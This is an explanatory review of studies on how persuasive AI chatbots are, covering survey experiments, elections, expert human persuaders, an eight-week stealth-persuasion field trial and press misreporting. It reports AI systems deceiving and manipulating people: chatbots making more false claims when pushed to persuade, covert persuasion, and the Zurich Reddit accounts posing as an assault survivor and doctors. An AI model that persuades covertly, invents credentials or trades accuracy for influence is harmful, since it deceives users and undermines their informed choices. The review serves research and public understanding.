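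With this second method, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result supports Hackenburg's claim that small, widely available models can catch up with large commercial ones. The commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that this is because the commercial models' drafts vary less, which leaves the software less to choose from.

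### Conversations before elections

In the same month, *Nature* published an experiment by Hause Lin, David Rand and others about candidates in real elections. More than 2,300 people in the US exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal by Vargiu and Nai (2025). The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* names the candidates as Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary by Nature Asia.

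In the US, the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is roughly twice the effect of the average campaign ad in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, which moved favorability by about 1.2 points on the same scale. But these points measure stated support, which may not translate into votes.

The chatbots mainly persuaded people who initially opposed the candidate, while supporters became at most slightly more favorable. Discussing a candidate's policies worked better than discussing their personality. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs.

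Lisa Argyle, who led the PNAS study of conversation, reviewed both papers for *Science* in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025). She notes that the effects on opinions of candidates were weakest in the US, where party loyalties are strong. This fits earlier research, in which opinions about well-known candidates change less than opinions about policies that people rarely discuss. The 9.4-point average from the UK conversations, which were all about issues, is therefore a poor guide to how far a chatbot could shift an election.

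### More claims, less accuracy

The model was most persuasive when instructed to give facts and evidence. This worked better than instructions to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

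Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The instructions also change other things about the conversations, so this doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Lin and others tested whether facts matter by telling a chatbot not to use them, and Argyle reports that it became much less persuasive.

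Many of the claims were false. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the UK conversations, and a version with web search rated each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). These ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, but this was checked on only 198 messages, all written by one version of GPT-4o. 81% of claims scored above 50, but the share fell when models had to use facts in their arguments.

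| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, instructions to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Other changes that made models more persuasive also reduced accuracy. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. Picking the most promising reply reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Training by imitation, which did not make models significantly more persuasive, raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

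To test whether false claims persuade people or are just a side effect of making many claims, the researchers told one model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than before, but this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 points. The conversations as a whole provide better evidence. Across them, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Rand made the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, saying, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The false claims more likely appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of well-supported ones.

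Readers don't seem to notice when a persuader's claims are false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Scoring claims one by one also misses selective use of facts. Rand warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

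In all three countries in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots reproduced imbalances in what the models "know", even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be with every advantage combined. They used machine learning to select the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal facts. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

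### Chatbots against campaign videos

None of these experiments included human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign videos. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 people on Prolific to one of two issues. The chatbots (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

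On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who agreed with their side by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. These are changes in the share of people who agreed, so they can't be compared directly with the average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale in the UK experiments.

The comparison on the minimum wage is less reliable. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used an estimate from their own earlier study, in which a video had an effect of 9.7 points. Reweighting that estimate to match the new participants reduced it to 5.9. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points is more than double the reweighted estimate but only 40% larger than the original, so the size of their advantage depends heavily on the reweighting. Reweighting also halved the standard error, which is surprising because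 it usually makes an estimate less precise.

People also spent much more time with the chatbots than with the videos. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. A campaign choosing between the two formats would care about the total effect, but the experiment can't show whether the chatbots argued better than the people in the videos or just for longer.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time the chatbots always argued against the participant's own view, and there was no video. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The researchers attribute the chatbots' lead over ads to recent gains in general ability, since an older Claude model in their earlier study had only matched ads. But general ability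 can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 persuaded people least even though they describe it as far ahead of earlier models on a difficult test of expert knowledge.

The instructions to use facts, copied from the UK experiments, made no overall difference to persuasion on these two issues. They made some models slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### Debaters, canvassers and a limit on speed

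*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, another study led by Hackenburg, reports on 18,978 text conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants talked with either a person or one of six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a model. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten UK policies. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

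All the human persuaders except the randomly recruited workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policies by voting on which they could argue most persuasively. The "tournament winners" were the best of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over four rounds.

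| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

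The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average, more than every group of human persuaders, and the differences were highly significant. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The 4.1-point gap in the table is between the coached debaters and the AI in the same experiment.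 Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points.

In normal conditions, the AI models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to message lengths and delays like the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This interval is narrow enough to show that the two were nearly equal, unlike the intervals for the null results on tailored messages.

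The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it can make, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limit. Across 13 groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. But it can't be the full explanation. The coached debaters' increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. People may use each claim more effectively, or the delay itself may have made the AI less persuasive.

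The chat rules also made persuasion harder for the humans. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and blocked typing while a persuader waited for a reply. Professionals who could paste in prepared answers might narrow the gap.

### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for Save the Children. The firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

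The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from the ratio of these figures, which is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a narrower interval, from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Participants talked to a stranger in writing and gave away money they had just received, so the result may not hold for face-to-face appeals or larger sums.

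### What remains after a month

In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the election experiments, Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

In a longer follow-up to the expert study, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to a person or an AI.

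A small effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Still, little of the immediate shift lasted, at least after one conversation. About four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser received another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

### How much personal facts add

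The best single estimate of the gain from personalization is 0.43 points, from the UK experiments. It combines three methods. The first gave the model the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The second trained models on conversations that included these details and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third used the same details to choose between drafted replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

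The 0.43-point gain is about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 points. Ordinary experiments are too small to detect it reliably. If people gave their opinion only once and the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher would need about 53,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The election experiments also gave some chatbots personal facts, and Argyle reports that they found no gain, as one would expect if the true gain is half a point.

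The debate study and the PNAS studies seemed to disagree partly because their headline results came from different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues emphasized the advantage of GPT-4 with personal facts over human opponents, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with generic ones by the same model. In the debate study, the equivalent comparison is between GPT-4 with and without personal facts, and the corrected result is a 48.7% gain in odds that is not significant.

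With the usual conversion between standard deviations and odds, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 3% to 5% higher odds, depending on how widely opinions vary. This is near the bottom of the debate study's interval of −2.9% to 127.6%. The 0.43-point gain is also within the interval of −3.6 to +0.8 points from Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment. A gain of about half a point is therefore compatible with all of these studies, and the debate study's estimate of 48.7% is probably much too high because it came from only 150 people in each group.

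Some of the disagreement may still be real. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring clearly hurt messages about sanctions on China, which a small average gain doesn't explain. Personal facts might also matter more in a formal debate, where the software assigned people's sides, than in an open conversation, where a model without those facts can learn a lot as people explain their own views. And the UK experiments did not use personality traits, so they don't test Teeny and Matz's argument that psychological facts would work better than demographic ones.

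### Whether models now beat people

Until recently, experiments found language models and people about equally persuasive on average. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of the two, drawn from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the difference is half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3.

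The interval describes the average, and the individual studies varied much more. About 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and topic. Together these seemed to account for 82% of it, but the analysis fitted five factors, far too many for 12 estimates. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models after adjusting for the other factors, which is hard to believe.

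The tie is also out of date, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The expert study tested models released up to 2026 in long conversations, where they could make full use of their speed, and found that they led by 4 to 8 points. In December 2025, Argyle judged AI "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader about the average political issue". The results against debaters and canvassers have superseded that judgment for written conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part.

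There is still no good evidence that models write more persuasive single messages than people. In the PNAS experiment on model size, none of the 24 models, all from 2024 or earlier, did significantly better than messages by people. The debate study fits this pattern. GPT-4 had to argue in one or two sentences at a time, and without personal facts it had no significant lead over ordinary people, perhaps because the short format took away its main advantage.

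The expert study does not show what happens when people can use advantages of their own. Its persuaders could not speak aloud, meet anyone in person or draw on existing relationships, and nobody argued for the other side, as rivals would in a campaign. But the result of slowing the AI down doesn't make its lead artificial, because chatbots outside the experiment don't have to wait 92 seconds before replying.

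## Evidence from ordinary chatbot use

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far signed up to take part, usually for money. Outside a study, people open a chatbot to fix an email or plan a meal, and they can close it if it starts arguing about taxes. Its influence on public opinion therefore depends on who will listen to it and for how long, which a survey experiment can't measure.

### What a paid survey supplies

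Participants in the UK experiments chatted for longer than they had to, but they had already set aside time for a study, so their attention was guaranteed. Voters who get a text message from a campaign can delete it.

The researchers also choose the topic. Someone might go a year without asking a chatbot about the minimum wage, while a participant assigned to that topic discusses it for nine minutes. Participants then hear no reply from the other side. During a campaign, a voter who hears the case for one candidate soon hears the case for the other, so a chatbot that moves people by several points when unopposed may move them much less once a rival has replied.

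Participants usually give their opinion within minutes of the last message, while the arguments are fresh. In the follow-ups a month later, only a third to two fifths of the effect remained. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* also notes that participants, unlike voters in a real campaign, are paid, give informed consent and are briefed beforehand.

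The comparison with the control group is still fair, but the results apply only to people who are already listening.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

Kalla (2026) removed several of these features at once in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, also worked on the review of 49 campaign experiments and the comparison of chatbots with campaign videos. In a preregistered field experiment, conducted during people's ordinary activities rather than inside a survey, he randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups.

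| Group | What participants used | Shift in attitudes | Equivalent on a two-option question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion | A custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| Overt persuasion | An unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |
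| Comparison | An unmodified chatbot | (baseline) | (baseline) |

One openly persuasive conversation changed people's opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the effects would be about 9 points and a little under 1 point, respectively. The larger effect is close to the 9.4-point average in the UK experiments, so the result for overt persuasion is roughly in line with the earlier surveys.

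The overt group makes the small stealth effect informative because it rules out the possibility that Kalla had picked stubborn people or a policy on which nobody changes their mind. The comparison group, which had an ordinary chatbot, rules out the possibility that political views changed because of events in the news or because of using any chatbot for two months.

A small stealth effect is still possible. With three equal groups of about 1,050 people, the 95% confidence interval for it would run from roughly −0.05 to 0.12 SD, or be narrower if the analysis adjusted for people's starting opinions. Even the upper end is only a third of the effect of one overt conversation.

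The reason for the small effect is less clear. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so the 0.034 depends on both how often that happened and how far the arguments moved people when it did. The average would be 0.036 if one participant in ten had discussed the policy and moved as far as people did in the overt conversation, or if every participant had discussed it and moved a tenth as far. In the first case, a chatbot could have a much larger effect by steering conversations towards the policy, at the risk that users would notice. In the second, hidden arguments are weak even when the subject comes up.

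Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is convincing for chatbots that people open for their own purposes, but less so for a campaign that starts the conversation, where the risk depends on how many people reply.

The experiment also covered one policy and one chatbot, and its users had agreed to take part in a study. The chatbot always argued against what the person already believed, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot affects people who have no opinion or people it agrees with too readily.

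### Influence nobody asked for

Kalla's experiment used a chatbot instructed to persuade. A language model might also influence people without being told to, through a slant picked up in training or through the way it answers.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday advice. They wrote opening questions based on 40 popular posts from four Reddit communities, which covered marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things. Language models then wrote both sides of 6,000 conversations. The model playing the chatbot was told to persuade in some conversations and had only minimal instructions about how to respond in the others.

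Of 7,657 replies that language models wrote without instructions to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 highly rated human comments on the same posts. The models relied mainly on logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People appealed more often to negative emotions and personal experience, and only people made threats.

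The figure is near 100% largely because the audit defines persuasion broadly. The researchers used a list of 40 techniques that includes logical appeals and encouragement, and it is hard to give useful advice without using either. In their example, a chatbot tells a student with depression that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, and this counts as "social proof". They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the techniques, although it was one of the five models being audited. The audit shows how models write, but it involved no real users, so it can't show whether the responses change anyone's mind.

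Experiments with readers have had mixed results. Shu and others (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) found in a study of 1,912 participants that a chatbot's summaries of history shifted people's opinions, even though nobody had asked for persuasive summaries. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a pooled persuasive effect of about 3.5 percentage points (an odds ratio of 1.48) when the model was told to argue for a side, but no detectable effect when it answered without that instruction.

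That null result is stronger than most in this field because the researchers had set in advance the smallest effect they would care about, and the confidence interval for the natural condition excluded it. The comparison of generic and tailored messages had no such test. The two findings can both be right if people have fewer settled views about historical events than about current politics, though neither experiment tested that explanation.

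Language models can also influence people who are using them for another task. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a news agency report, describes an experiment in *Science Advances* in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with the help of an AI. The researchers had set the AI to lean left on some issues and right on others. Participants' views moved towards the AI's position whether it leaned left or right, and they moved more than when participants saw similar suggestions as static text. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, didn't reduce the effect.

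In both this experiment and Kalla's, the AI promoted an agenda its users hadn't chosen. The results may differ because the writing task made everyone think about the issue and write about it themselves, while Kalla's participants could spend eight weeks asking about other things.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to get evidence from real arguments without telling the participants. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts received 137 "deltas", which posters award to comments that change their minds.

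Some accounts posted generic arguments, some imitated the community's style, and some tailored their arguments to the poster's age, gender and politics, which the researchers inferred from the poster's public history on the site. The reported success rate was 18% for tailored arguments and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for human users. The one-point gain from personalization was small, as in the controlled experiments.

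The comparison with humans is harder to interpret. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives about 8%, less than half of either reported rate, so the researchers probably divided by a smaller total. The AI accounts' lead over human users is meaningful only if the researchers counted human comments the same way. The human baseline also includes comments people wrote quickly, while every AI comment was meant to win a delta.

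The forum also differs from ordinary life. People who post there have asked to hear the other side and will read long replies, so they are attentive in the way that survey participants are.

The study ended because of its ethical problems. The people who argued with these accounts had not consented to an experiment and didn't know they were talking to an AI. One account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and others posed as doctors, lawyers or members of ethnic minorities. The community bans undisclosed AI accounts, and the researchers contacted its moderators only after collecting the data. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment by hand for harmful content. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", and the label fits the made-up biographies, which gave readers a false reason to trust the arguments.

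Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analyzed the tactics in the AI comments. They argue that rules requiring AI accounts to identify themselves would not be enough, and that auditors should also examine how an AI system makes itself seem credible.

Kalla's design avoids much of this difficulty, since his participants knew they were in a study. But knowing this may have led them to use the chatbot a little differently from how they would have used their own.

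### From a conversation to a number of voters

A large effect on each listener can still add up to very little if few people listen. The number of people whose opinion is still different some time later is roughly

people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share of the effect that lasts.

The table applies this to a chatbot that contacts voters by text message and to a video ad. All the inputs are invented.

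| | Chatbot by text message | Video ad |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 2% | 60% |
| Effect on those who engage | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Share left after a month | 40% | 40% |
| People still persuaded | 400 | 1,200 |

The chatbot is ten times as persuasive as the ad, but it changes only a third as many minds because few of the people it texts reply. It would match the ad if 6% of them replied.

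CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that in the 2026 US midterms, the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts from an AI chatbot. About 400 people had a conversation with it, or 1.7% of the texts sent. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and got over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. The rate per voter may be higher, since some people probably received several texts.

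Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand as saying that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched their voting intention after talking to a chatbot. If the US figure held for the 400 people who talked to Parsi's chatbot, 16 would have switched. If a third of the effect remained after a month, as in the US experiment, about five of them would still have held their new voting intention.

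People who reply to a campaign's text also differ from paid participants. They may be unusually interested, or they may already support the candidate, so their views can't shift much. But Marty Santalucia of Vector says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour, far longer than the nine-minute conversations in the UK experiments, though his firm sells the service.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla, Le and three co-authors, 2025) separates persuasion into a "receive" step, in which a person encounters a message, and an "accept" step, in which it changes their mind. Survey experiments measure only the "accept" step. The researchers ran two survey experiments and then simulated a real campaign to estimate the cost per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to engage at all.

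Researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, but found the traditional methods easier to scale up, according to the news site PsyPost. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a campaign texts a million people an invitation to talk to a chatbot, at 3 cents each, and persuades 400 of them. That costs $30,000, or $75 per persuaded voter. Showing an ad to a million people at 12 cents each and persuading 1,200 costs $120,000, or $100 per persuaded voter. The campaign can buy more airtime, but texting the same million people again probably won't bring as many replies as the first time.

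The price advantage is also fragile. If only 1.2% of people reply instead of 2%, the chatbot persuades 240 voters at $125 each. Participants in the survey experiments knew they were talking to an AI in a scientific study, which PsyPost notes may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would. If a campaign's chatbot had a smaller effect, the cost would rise further. Chen and colleagues also made their estimate when a chatbot only matched a campaign ad in their surveys. Newer models beat the ads, which lowers the cost per persuaded voter but doesn't raise the reply rate.

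### The argument from attention

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues against alarm. He accepts the experimental results, including those on donations, but thinks persuading someone who is already listening is the "easy" part. Getting their attention is difficult, and he argues that making arguments easier to produce does little to help, because everyone competing for that attention can produce them too.

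Karthik Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their time and trust the AI by default. He also suspects that people who agree to take part don't hold their views very strongly. He argues that if chatbots were superhuman persuaders outside the laboratory, their influence should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use them.

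He looks for it first in the midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it, and the Republicans lost badly. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites the campaign chatbots that few voters answered. (He attributes the hour-long conversations to the same campaign as the 1.7% reply rate, but they are Santalucia's figure.)

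This is reasonable evidence against enormous effects but weak evidence about modest ones. An election has no control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. A four-point polling error would hide an effect of a point or so. The ads also used a different kind of persuasion from the one that did so well in the experiments. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, many of them altered real photographs and videos or showed scenes too absurd to believe, such as a candidate defacing a Bible with a crayon. They provide little evidence about the effect of a chatbot that answers a voter's questions for ten minutes.

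Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is more directly about attention. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA reports a similar 2026 finding by the research firm Graphika, that three China-linked networks on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

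Saifuddin Ahmed, who analyzed the Reddit comments with Jaidka, told CNA that an operation must first reach people and that most small ones fail to, though they do better when influencers or politicians share their material. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that some attempts may not have been discovered yet. A search for visible failures will tend to miss operations that succeeded without being noticed.

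### Slow accumulation, close races and trusted chatbots

One reply to the argument from attention is that influence may build up from shifts too small to notice. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute in which researchers asked models from several companies to improve human-written posts on disputed topics. The rewritten posts consistently leaned in certain directions, such as towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when the models were told to preserve the meaning. In simulations based on real X and Facebook networks, these small changes gradually moved opinion across whole communities.

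The rewriting was observed in the models themselves, but the spread of opinion was simulated, and it depends on how readily the simulated people copy one another and how quickly they revert. Kalla's eight-week study is the closest thing to a direct test, and it found a shift of 0.034 SD. If nothing faded, a year at the same pace would add up to about 0.22 SD, well over half the effect of an open conversation. But if only a third of the shift survived from one month to the next, as happened after the election conversations, the total would level off near 0.04 SD however long people kept using the chatbot.

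In the follow-up to the expert study, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained after five to ten months. A small part of a shift may therefore persist and could accumulate, but no experiment has yet run long enough to test this.

Ahmed thinks the larger danger is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, partly because the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence as made up. Election results and experiments about a single policy would not detect this loss.

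Small effects can also matter when a race is close. If half the voters in a district use the same chatbot and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the first candidate loses half a point and the second gains half a point. The margin changes by a full point, and some elections are decided by less than that. Campaigns already spend heavily on ads that move opinion by about as much as Kalla's stealth chatbot appears to have moved it.

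But the one-point shift in his experiment was in opinions of an economic policy, and opinions of candidates are harder to change. Whoever was behind the chatbot would also have to reach half the electorate with the same slant without anyone exposing it.

The most serious reply to the argument from attention is that a company with a popular chatbot, unlike a stranger, already has people's attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post about much more capable future systems, argues that an AI might shape almost all the information a person sees, including what reaches them through friends and social media, and that people might be unable to avoid its influence. It also argues that rival AI systems might not reliably expose one another's lies.

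Kalla's experiment is a partial answer to this, because his participants also had access to a chatbot for weeks and it barely changed their views. But people may trust an assistant more after relying on it for years, and one that slants its answers on hundreds of subjects would have many more chances to influence them than one that does so only when a single policy comes up.

The Oxford researchers recreated X's feature for explaining posts and found that Grok, the model behind it, was more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. They then removed X's instructions to the model one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line telling it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

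## How the results entered discussions of AI risk

Concern about persuasive AI came before most of the experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts began their PNAS article by noting that researchers and industry leaders listed persuasiveness as a primary safety concern. They cited a survey of thousands of AI researchers and a 2023 Futurism article headlined "Sam Altman warns that AI is learning 'Superhuman Persuasion'". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

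A model could become that persuasive by arguing better than people do, or by using personal data to find the argument that works best on each person. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only the use of personal data. The public had worried about such targeting since Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm, used data from 50 million Facebook users to target political ads in the 2016 US presidential election.

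Robert West, one of the researchers on the debate study, drew the same comparison after the preprint came out. In EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, he says the 82% figure surprised the team, and he imagines connecting people's Facebook likes to a language model, which he calls "Cambridge Analytica on steroids." But the 82% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters. The test of whether personal data helps is the difference between GPT-4 with personal facts and GPT-4 without them, and that difference is not significant after the correction of September 2026.

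Hackenburg and Margetts were less alarmed, concluding that personalization with the models of the time was unlikely to make static political messages dramatically more persuasive. They published their data but share the code for their targeting application only case by case, because later models might make it more effective.

### What the 64% and 81% became in the press

News coverage in May 2025 turned the debate study's two headline figures into several different claims. Some of the confusion began with the publisher, Springer Nature, whose press release, reproduced by Scimex, first describes GPT-4 as more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, and a few sentences later as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents".

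The second version is wrong because the 64% figure is a share of untied pairs, not a measure of how much further GPT-4 moved people. In the preprint's raw averages, the human effect was negative, so it makes no sense to call GPT-4's effect 64% larger.

The Swiss technology magazine PCtipp repeated the mistake in *KIs sind deutlich überzeugender als Menschen*. Aliyeva (2025) did too, writing in *GPT-4 neural network provides more convincing answers than humans during dialogue* that GPT-4 was 64% more effective than people at answering arguments and defending its position. The researchers measured only how far the participants' own opinions moved, not how well either side defended its position.

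Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*, on the technology site eWeek, that AI won 64% of online arguments and was 81% more likely to shift opinions. The 64% excludes ties, and GPT-4 came out ahead in only about 47% of all pairs. The 81% is an increase in odds, and the chance of ending on the opponent's side was only about 50% higher (roughly 38% against 25%).

*Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* (Dolan, 2025) explained the ties correctly for PsyPost readers. The headline quotes Francesco Salvi, who also called the 64% "a landslide". GPT-4's opponents were paid survey participants with ten minutes to type, so this is a weaker kind of "superhuman" than the one people usually worry about. The 2026 experiments against champion debaters and professional canvassers support the word much better, at least for written conversations.

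Salvi gave Dolan an example of GPT-4 using information about people to choose its arguments. When it argued for a universal basic income, it presented the policy to Republicans as a way to promote growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. The example doesn't show that this tailoring made them more likely to agree.

### Who has taken up the correction

Most of the 2025 headlines compared GPT-4 with people, and the correction did not change that comparison. The correction does matter for reports that attributed GPT-4's advantage to personal information. Dolan wrote that GPT-4 with personal information was significantly more persuasive than "any other opponent", which would include GPT-4 without it. In November 2026 Dolan's article still made this claim, with no note about the correction.

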